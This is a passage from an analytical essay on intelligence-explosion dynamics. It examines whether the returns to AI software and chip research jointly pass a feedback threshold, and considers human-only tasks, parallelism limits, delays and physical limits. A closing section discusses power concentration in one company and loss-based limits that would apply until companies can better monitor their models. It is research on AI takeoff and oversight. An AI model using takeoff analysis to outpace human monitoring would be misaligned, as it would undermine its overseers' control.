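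The next table converts the hardware contributions into values of c.

| Software research | Contribution needed | c if r_H = 5 | c if r_H = 2 | c if r_H = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_S = 1.5, e = 2/3 | 0.25 | 5% | 13% | 36% |
| r_S = 0.96, e = 2/3 | 0.42 | 8% | 21% | 59% |
| r_S = 0.96, e = 1 | 0.51 | 10% | 26% | 73% |

At r_H = 5, AI could leave most chip research to people and machines. At r_H = 0.7, with Ho and Whitfill's software return, AI would have to do nearly all of the 60% of chip research that Forethought counts as thinking, and if experiments can't be replaced at all, the required share is above both ceilings. These values of r_H have to cover all the inputs to chip research. Forethought's reduced figure of 3 already leaves out the physical inputs, so multiplying it by c = 0.6 would subtract them twice.

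If c is close to zero, only (1 − e) × r_S remains, and software has to pass the threshold on its own with the experiments that the available compute allows. Human research would still improve chips, and companies could still buy more of them, but that growth would come from outside the loops. With r_S at 1.5 and e at two thirds, AI labour would grow four times as fast as the supply of computation and would accelerate only if that supply did.

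## Tasks AI cannot do and limits to parallel research

Adding the hardware and software returns is informative only if more AI labour always speeds up research. It might not, either because some tasks still need people, who are scarce, or because a field already has as many researchers as can usefully work on it at once.

### When people keep some of the tasks

Suppose a project takes six months of work that AI can do, followed by six months of work that only people can do. If AI becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12. If AI becomes a hundred times as fast, the project still takes just over six months, so no improvement in AI can make such research more than twice as fast.

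The elasticity of substitution (ε) applies to tasks as well as to labour and experiments. In this project, ε is 0.5. Davidson and colleagues calculate the required automation shares with ε set to 1, which lets AI labour make up for any shortage of people. If ε is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. The table gives total research effort when AI does one of two equally important tasks and the human work on the other stays constant.

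| AI labour | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

These columns differ little when AI labour has only doubled, so evidence from the early stages of automation is a poor guide to whether a ceiling exists.

A permanent ceiling on the share of tasks AI can do prevents an explosion, however high the returns. Suppose people keep half of the tasks in both software and chip research, with ε at 0.5, r_S at 1.2 and r_H at 4. At first, 1% more AI labour adds 0.5% to research effort, so the two loops add up to 2.6 and progress accelerates. Once AI labour has quadrupled, another 1% adds only 0.2%, because the human half of the work now takes up most of the time. The sum falls below 1, and the acceleration ends, when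 AI labour reaches about 4.2 times its initial level. Higher returns only delay this point. If r_S and r_H added up to 100, it would come when AI labour reached 99 times its initial level.

If chip research always includes some tasks that only humans can do, but software research does not, the hardware term shrinks toward zero and the software term must exceed the threshold on its own. The reverse is true if only software research includes such tasks.

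The ceiling may still be very high. Tadepalli lets people leave the tasks that AI has taken over and concentrate on the rest. In the 12-month project, twice as many people would then work on the human half and finish it in three months, so research could go four times as fast. In general, unlimited AI labour multiplies research effort by

(1 / human-only share of tasks)^(1 / (1 − ε))

| Human-only share of tasks | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.61 |
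|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.9 times |
| 10% | 27 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 720 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times |

The last column uses Tadepalli's central value for ε, which comes from an Epoch AI model of automation. A ceiling of 10,000 times the present research effort rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but it would allow enormous progress first.

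### How fast automation must advance

The ceiling stays fixed only if the list of human tasks does. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek reply to the bottleneck objection that the explosion threshold survives if automation keeps advancing fast enough. The formula for the ceiling shows how fast that is. For people never to hold research back, the ceiling must rise at least as quickly as AI labour:

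m ≥ (1 − ε) × g

Here m is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and g is the growth rate of AI labour. If ε is 0.5, m must be at least half of g, so the human-only share must fall by at least 29% each time AI labour doubles. A share that starts at 50% can be at most 35% after one doubling, 25% after two, and 1.6% after ten, when AI labour is about a thousand times as large.

An explosion would require automation to speed up as AI improves. If the human-only share instead shrank by a constant 30% a year (continuously compounded), the ceiling would rise by 60% a year at ε = 0.5. Research effort could then grow no faster than that in the long run, and technology would settle into exponential growth.

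If automation is too slow to keep up with AI labour, the returns count for less. Let x be the percentage by which a field's human-only share shrinks when AI labour grows by 1%. Combining the ceiling with the sum rule gives

r_S × x_S / (1 − ε) + r_H × x_H / (1 − ε) > 1

Each fraction x / (1 − ε) is capped at 1, because research effort can't grow faster than AI labour when the number of people is constant. The next table uses ε = 0.5 and r_S = 0.6. It shows results for different paces of automation in chip research, assuming that automation of software research keeps up fully.

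| Fall in the human-only share of chip research per doubling of AI labour | Sum if r_H = 0.7 | Sum if r_H = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.30 | 4.6 |
| 19% | 1.02 | 3.0 |
| 7% | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.6 |

If the hardware return is 4, the hardware and software loops will together accelerate even if chip research automates slowly. If the return is 0.7, they will accelerate only if the automation of chip research advances more than 57% as fast as the full condition requires.

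Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of time horizons to estimate how fast the human-only share of software research is shrinking. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli fits a curve to the lengths of METR's 96 tasks and infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to larger training runs, and estimates that the human-only share is shrinking 3.45 times as fast as an explosion on fixed chips requires (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22).

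In Tadepalli's simulations, automation is fast enough in 85% of cases. In 49%, software efficiency also improves fast enough, and only those cases produce an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

The simulations hold the stock of chips fixed. In 37% of cases, AI takes over tasks quickly enough, but efficiency gains don't supply enough AI labour to do them. Better chips could supply that labour, so a joint explosion may be possible in many of these cases. Better chips would also allow larger training runs, which would speed up automation further.

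The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer than it. But deciding which research direction to drop might take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond AI, and a few such decisions could limit how much AI speeds up research. METR's tasks also come from software and research work, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly AI could take over the laboratory work in chip research.

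### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect the remaining human tasks to slow an explosion greatly. They call tasks "weak links" when ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, because the scarcest task then limits the output of the whole economy. At their preferred value of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth if AI became infinitely productive at work that now accounts for a third of national income and nothing else changed. At ε = 0.75, output would more than triple.

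Their evidence comes from the history of the US economy. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even if the machines already in use had still improved as fast as they did. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. This supports Davidson and colleagues' emphasis on continuing automation as much as it supports the pessimists.

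The estimate depends on knowing which tasks businesses had automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". In the main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

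They then simulate a future in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve at their historical rate. In the other, they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry. The model's own explosion threshold is again 1.

| | Historical rate | Computer-industry rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of feedback (threshold 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
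| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Long-run result if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

The computer-industry version is far above its threshold, but growth still takes about 40 years to explode, starting from 2020. A single equation with the same feedback and the same initial growth would reach infinity in 23 years. The weak links account for much of the difference, because growth doesn't explode until machines have taken over nearly all human tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year in both versions. In the slower version, it would take about 75 years to tell whether growth was going to explode or slow down.

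These figures come from a preliminary draft of March 2026. Bayesian Investor (2026), in a blog post criticizing the work, gives the fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040 but expects at least 30% by then, mainly because automation could happen earlier than the economists assume.

The simulations are a weak test of the sum rule because Jones and Tonetti model one stock of ideas for the whole economy, with a return to research of one third, and don't separate AI software or chips from the rest. Returns of 1.2 and 4 in those two fields could coexist with slow growth elsewhere. The economy could have many weak links in nursing, construction and teaching that don't affect how fast AI improves algorithms.

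Both loops depend on whether research has weak links of its own. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones models AI's effect on a research field as depending on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. All three can differ between software and chips, so using a single value of ε for both fields is a simplification.

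### How many researchers can work at once

Even if AI did every task, a field might be unable to use all the available AI researchers. Jones's law allows for crowding through λ, but keeps its effect constant. With λ at 0.75, the value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, every doubling of the workforce makes progress 1.7 times as fast, whether the number of researchers rises from ten to twenty or from ten billion to twenty billion. The essay also considers the possibility that AI researchers might first take on the work that is easiest to divide, so that crowding gets worse as their number grows.

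Trammell argues that each level of technology has a maximum pace of progress that no number of researchers can exceed. Suppose engineers want to double a robot factory's productivity. However many there are, they can't do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts software for coordinating teams of AI agents as one example.

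Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. There are three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the standard models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

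The limit on parallel research affects the sum of returns in the same way as slow automation does. With returns of 0.6 and 0.7 and constant spending, the two feedback loops together are explosive if every 1% rise in AI labour raises the number of researchers each field can usefully employ by more than 0.77%, since 0.77 times the sum of 1.3 is about 1. With returns of 1.2 and 4, anything above 0.19% is enough.

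We can't tell from historical estimates of r which case applies. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, so the limit barely shows up in the data. A software return below 1 still rules out an explosion from software alone, but a return above 1 no longer guarantees one.

Parallel work can speed up AI research only so far, because experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips to finish any one of them sooner. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the related point that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero.

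The other source is coordination. A million AI researchers have to share and combine results without repeating one another's work. They should find this easier than people do, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's records immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. For now, copies of one model also tend to share the same biases, which makes them less useful as a team. More intelligent AI could get around part of the limit by adding to progress without adding more researchers to coordinate.

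Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group could get before this happens. Fixing the period helps to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Either could explain why progress levelled off as spending rose in the NanoGPT experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

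### Which field would reach the limit first

Trammell does not compare chip research with software research, so the comparison here is an inference. Chip research probably has the lower limit to parallel research, because its physical experiments take time and each design depends on what researchers learned from the last one. The robot factory resembles a chip plant much more than it resembles a software laboratory. Good simulations would raise the limit, but only for the parts of manufacturing that engineers understand well enough to simulate.

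Software research could still reach its limit before chip research does, even though its limit is higher. AI will probably take over software research first, and the number of AI workers in that field could grow very large while people still do most chip research.

A low limit in chip research would reduce the sum of the two returns more than a low limit in software research, because the hardware return is larger in most estimates. With r_S at 0.6 and r_H at 4, the two loops together stop accelerating if each 1% increase in AI labour raises the number of useful chip researchers by less than 0.1%. The required increase is small, but nobody has measured the actual increase.

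The hardware loop could also ease the limit on software progress by making chips faster. Faster chips shorten training runs whose steps must happen in order. Adding AI researchers can't shorten these runs, and neither can chips that are cheaper but no faster.

### The recursive reproduction number

Human tasks and crowding both weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number, which compares that feedback with the growing difficulty of progress (hardening), allows for such losses:

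reproduction number = transmitted fraction × potential gain / hardening

The potential gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The transmitted fraction is the share of that gain left after testing, review and integration into the next system. Burtsev notes that human review can become a bottleneck as AI produces more work. This would lower the transmitted fraction and could bring the number below the threshold of 1.

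For one fully automated loop that follows Jones's law, the reproduction number is r, defined as λ/β. A 1% gain in efficiency raises research productivity by λ per cent and makes further progress β per cent harder. In a partly automated loop where the contributions of different tasks multiply together, the reproduction number is f × r.

Burtsev combines several reproduction numbers only for laboratories that learn from one another. The same mathematics would apply to software and chip research, and if they shared an AI workforce, their joint number would be r_S + r_H. But the paper doesn't model the two separately. It treats hardware as a limit on which systems companies can afford to run, and in its numerical scenarios computing capacity grows by 25% a year however good AI becomes. Burtsev adds that more computation could strengthen the feedback, but the scenarios leave this out. A reproduction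 number below 1 for software on a given supply of chips would therefore not rule out a joint explosion.

The number can change as AI improves. In one scenario it starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of each gain gets through, and falls below 1 again as ideas get harder to find. Even this brief, slight crossing has a lasting effect. AI reaches broad competence in 13 years instead of 24 without feedback, and going from there to superintelligence takes 12 years instead of 72. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration because no direct estimates exist.

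In a 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the effect of better AI systems on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model of self-improving AI. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and computation and AI skills too narrow to help with research as a whole. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

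## Delays, physical limits and which loop decides takeoff

The claim that the sum of the returns decides takeoff depends on four premises. Better software and better chips must both raise AI labour, and the same AI workforce must work on both. The returns must also stay high enough over the relevant range of progress, and better chips must arrive soon enough to affect takeoff. Physical limits could lower the returns, and manufacturing delays could make the chips arrive too late.

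### How long each loop takes

A company can run better software on every chip it owns as soon as the software works, but a better chip design helps only as the company installs new chips. Suppose a new design doubles computation per dollar and the company replaces a quarter of its chips each year. After a year its total computation has risen by 25%, whereas software twice as efficient would have doubled the AI workforce on the first day.

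Forethought puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. In the hardware loop, manufacturers need many months to bring the new technology into their factories and print a stock of chips. The chip production loop needs new factories, which take years to build. Chan and colleagues are more pessimistic about hardware, saying its improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

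The delays also vary considerably within each loop. Fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker than training a new one. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design straight away, but improved ASML machines have to be built and installed first. Materials research can take far longer to reach a finished chip.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research and finally chip production. Chip research comes after software because its tasks are more varied and AI companies can't generate the training data for it themselves. Software research also produces results sooner, which gives a company in a hurry another reason to automate it first. Even if AI took over both kinds of research on the same day, the software loop could complete several cycles before the first AI-designed chips were running.

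Anthropic's recent models give a rough idea of the software loop's pace. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gives its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. The record includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. No chip manufacturer replaces its technology every one or two months. But the gaps between these models don't prove that the software loop runs that fast, because a company can train several models at once, and the September model may not have built on the August one.

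### Software progress between chip generations

Suppose AI does all software research, the stock of chips is constant, and r_S is 0.8. With no crowding (λ = 1), β is 1.25 and Jones's law becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−0.25)

The solution is

A = (1 + t / T)^4

where t is the time since full automation and T depends on the starting speed. Software therefore grows roughly as the fourth power of time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a table of such cases, in which every loop below the threshold follows a power of time that any exponential eventually overtakes. The growth rate here is 4 / (T + t), which falls towards zero.

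If the first doubling takes six months, T is about 32 months. After two years, software is 9.5 times as efficient, but its growth rate has fallen by 43%. Suppose the company then replaces all its chips with ones that compute twice as much. It can run twice as many AI researchers, which immediately doubles the speed of software progress. The table continues the example with the same replacement every two years. Each doubling time is calculated from the growth rate at that moment.

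| Years since full automation | Software relative to the start | Doubling time just before new chips | Doubling time just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.7 months | 4.8 months |
| 4 | 114 | 9.0 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 | 1,570 | 8.7 months | 4.3 months |

A fair test compares doubling times at the same point in successive chip generations, because the software loop looks as if it is dying out in the months before a replacement and starting to explode in the weeks around it. In this example, the doubling times settle at about 8.3 and 4.2 months because chips improve at a constant rate that AI doesn't affect. If AI also did the chip research and the returns summed to more than 1, the improvement from each generation to the next would eventually grow, and the doubling times would keep falling.

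Software feedback below the threshold can still produce a sudden jump. The six-month doubling time in the example is invented, and the loop might run much faster at the start of automation. In Forethought's simulation of a software explosion, by Davidson and Houlden, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast as a person. The median assumption is that this makes software progress eight times as fast as its recent pace. With a recent doubling time of three months, the first doubling after automation takes 11 days.

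With r_S at 0.8 and the other inputs at their medians, the simulation's equations give about 15 doublings in the first year. Those doublings would take nearly four years at the recent pace. Progress starts slowing immediately, but it is so fast at first that the slowdown would take months to matter.

### How delays change an explosion

A constant delay doesn't move the explosion threshold. In steady growth, the quality of chips designed two years ago rises at the same rate as that of chips designed today. AI labour therefore still grows at n / (1 − r_S − r_H), and no steady growth rate exists once r_S + r_H reaches 1.

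Above the threshold, the delay matters a lot. This example assumes returns of 0.6 and 0.7, constant spending and no crowding. Software initially improves at 100% a year and chip designs at 50%, both continuously compounded. In one version, every improvement in chip design immediately raises the computing power of the company's whole stock of chips. In the other, the company replaces all its chips every two years with the best design available at the time. The table shows AI labour relative to its starting level, measured just after any replacement.

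| Years | Software loop only, original chips | Both loops, new chips every two years | Both loops, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 9.6 | about 90 |
| 4 | 7 | 180 | Infinite after 3.1 years |
| 6 | 11 | 14,000 | – |
| 8 | 16 | 16 million | – |

With the delay, AI labour is still finite after eight years, but it grows about tenfold in the first chip generation and more than a thousandfold in the fourth. Even though the new chips arrive late, they make the software loop accelerate instead of fade. If the company could replace its chips every year, AI labour would be about 1,700 times its initial level after four years, instead of 180 times.

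Ord calls the time an improvement takes to go once round a loop its generation time. Growth reaches infinity only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, as in a process that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. In his example, AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the infinite series ends after four years. But if every cycle must take at least a day, or even a second, the series never ends, however much each cycle achieves.

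A minimum generation time rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but the growth rate can still rise, as the two-year chip generations show. If each cycle also improves AI by the same percentage, the growth rate stops rising and growth becomes exponential. Ord considers this outcome quite plausible. Progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerate while automation shortened the cycles, and settle at a much faster exponential rate once the cycles could get no shorter. It would later level off as AI approached some upper limit.

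The sum rule, by contrast, predicts that the gain per cycle keeps growing as long as the returns sum to more than 1. The two views are compatible if something outside the sum rule stops the gains from growing, such as a limit on how many researchers can work in parallel.

Generation times range from seconds to decades. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite the program that organises its work, while developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which ASML's machines use to print the finest circuits, could take decades. The shortest cycles improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

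The software loop may reach its minimum doubling time early. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed at recent central estimates, the pace of software progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The third doubling then takes 2.6 months, which is less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace, laboratories would have to get several doublings out of each training run or find them in improvements to existing models.

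More efficient training can shorten training runs, and Forethought's simulation gives much the same results when AI companies use part of their software gains to shorten them. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

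### When growth would explode

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated three cases above the threshold in their 2026 paper. The middle column applies the weights from their calibration.

| Tasks AI performs | Sum (threshold 1) | Time until growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |
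| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |

Of the two cases with equal automation, the one with the higher sum explodes earlier. The case with full software automation explodes first, even though its sum is below 1.51. This is probably because software already improves faster than the other technologies in the model, and full automation lets software research effort grow as fast as AI labour. Two economies with the same sum could therefore explode years apart, depending on which sector AI had automated.

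The simulated dates leave out most of what could delay an explosion. In the simulation, all existing chips wear out within one period, so better designs replace the whole stock at once. AI labour can make up for any shortage of people, software research needs no computation for experiments, and the returns never fall. But the simulation also keeps the automation shares constant. Real companies would presumably automate more tasks as AI improved, which would bring the date forward.

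Forethought's simulation models software progress alone, with a constant stock of chips. It gives about a 60% probability that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% probability that it would compress more than ten. "AI progress" here means recent progress from software and computing power together, so three years of it equals about six years of software progress. The results depend heavily on the initial speed-up, which ranges from 2 to 32 times, because doubling it halves the length of the whole explosion.

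### How far the technologies can improve

Returns to research fall as a technology nears its physical limits. If chips can improve only another thousandfold, or about ten doublings, returns must reach zero by the end of those doublings.

Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillionfold) through better software and 6 (a millionfold) through better chip technology. The present way of making chips allows only about two of those six. Getting all six would mean approaching Landauer's limit, a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computation. Reversible computing, which avoids the operations the limit applies to, could conceivably go further.

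Forethought derives the software figure by comparing AI training with human learning. It estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and supposes that the first AI to match top experts needs 10^29 operations of training. Matching the brain's efficiency would then gain five orders of magnitude. The other seven are a guess at how far AI could surpass that efficiency, since the brain gets little data for its size and spends much of its time on things irrelevant to research. Davidson and Houlden later put the total at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, starting from an AI trained with 10^28 operations.

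Recent training runs suggest that software may have less room left to improve. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations each. If an AI that could replace top researchers also needed only 10^26, it would be two orders of magnitude less efficient than a person instead of five, and the room for improvement after full automation would shrink from 12 orders of magnitude to 9. Training that needs less compute makes an early start to the software loop more likely, but it also means researchers have already used up some of the possible gains.

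Forethought's simulation lowers r_S by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden warn that this could be too aggressive or too conservative. The next table applies the same rule to both technologies, with limits 12 orders of magnitude away for software and 6 for chips. It assumes that cumulative research grows by the same proportion in both fields, and shows how much AI labour grows before the relevant sum of returns falls to 1 and acceleration ends.

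| Initial returns | Software loop alone | Hardware loop alone | Both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_S = 1.2, r_H = 4 | 2 orders of magnitude | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| r_S = 0.6, r_H = 2 | No acceleration | 3 | 6.7 |
| r_S = 0.6, r_H = 0.7 | No acceleration | No acceleration | 3.6 |

In the first row, the two loops together keep growth accelerating over a much longer stretch than the separate figures suggest. By the time AI labour has grown by 6.7 orders of magnitude, both returns have fallen to 1 or below, and growth accelerates for another three orders of magnitude only because the returns add together. The sum rule therefore matters late in an explosion even when either loop could have started it. In the second row, neither return is adjusted for more capable AI, and the acceleration is about a third shorter.

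If chip researchers never get beyond the present paradigm and its two orders of magnitude, the figure for both loops in the first row falls from 9.9 to 4.4. Progress then continues at a declining rate towards the limits, as it does in any loop below the threshold.

If physical limits are distant, progress can also reach a higher top speed, because it has longer to accelerate. Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years, though it offers this as a theoretical maximum, not a forecast. The argument for chip production is that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, within days. That proves little about factories, since a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

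### Returns measured while training runs grew

The measured returns may also be too high from the beginning, since some past efficiency gains depended on training runs getting larger.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the measured efficiency gain is about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 algorithms by training a model with 10^25 operations. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, a gain of 2.5 times.

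The corrected gain is 24% smaller in logarithms, the scale on which r measures progress. That correction would lower Davidson and Houlden's median r_S from 1.2 to 0.91, moving the software loop below the threshold. Even a modest correction can therefore matter, though Davidson made up the numbers behind this one. He expects the real correction to be smaller because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. His argument is weaker for published estimates that compare models trained several years apart.

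Whether the two loops together reach the threshold depends less on the correction, since at an r_S of 0.91 hardware has to contribute only 0.09 to bring the plain sum to 1.

### Whether the sum decides takeoff

The two loops can pass the threshold together even when neither does alone, so whether acceleration eventually happens depends on the sum of their returns. The software loop mostly determines how suddenly it happens. If that loop is above the threshold by itself, it could transform AI within a year or two, before AI-designed chips had replaced much of the existing stock. The hardware return would then have little effect on the explosion's first year, but it would affect how long the explosion lasted and how far it went.

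The best argument for putting software first is that, as Kaplan writes, algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The modest size of Anthropic's training runs fits that account. If software already provides most of the progress while people do much of the research, automating that research could quickly make a large difference. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers made the recent algorithmic progress while they could run a growing number of experiments, so it doesn't show that software would keep improving as fast on a fixed stock of chips.

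The case for summing the two loops is strongest if the software loop is weak or short-lived. In the table above, a software return that starts at 1.2 and falls as the limits approach supports only two orders of magnitude of accelerating progress. A large explosion would then need better chips, even though software would have started it. If the hardware return is anywhere near 4, chip research alone would restart the acceleration, and software would mainly prolong it and make it faster.

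Forethought describes three scenarios that differ in how much the software loop can do:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress. AI and robots also have to build factories, so the explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It eventually becomes extremely fast, with doubling times of months or less.
- In the bumpy scenario, software progress explodes but slows after about three orders of magnitude. Better chips, and perhaps more factories, later start a second explosion, which is slow at first.
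- In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips and building factories, and the hardware loop takes over before anyone notices a slowdown.

The gradual scenario corresponds to r_S and r_H summing to less than 1, with chip production supplying the rest. The bumpy scenario is close to what the sum rule predicts if the software return starts slightly above 1 and then falls below it. If r_S were below 1 from the start, the slowdown between the initial burst of progress and the arrival of AI-designed chips could last years.

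The scenarios also differ in who has to take part. A software explosion needs only an AI company with enough chips, most likely an American one. Forethought warns that a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in a single company. A joint explosion also needs the firms that design chips, manufacture them and build the chipmaking machines. Those firms are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and any of them could slow the hardware loop by refusing to cooperate. If the explosion also required new factories, mines and power stations, countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would play a larger part.

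An agreement among AI companies to slow down would therefore cover most of a software explosion but only part of a joint one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pass each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A limit based on loss alone would miss improvements made after pretraining, which are among the quickest parts of the software loop.
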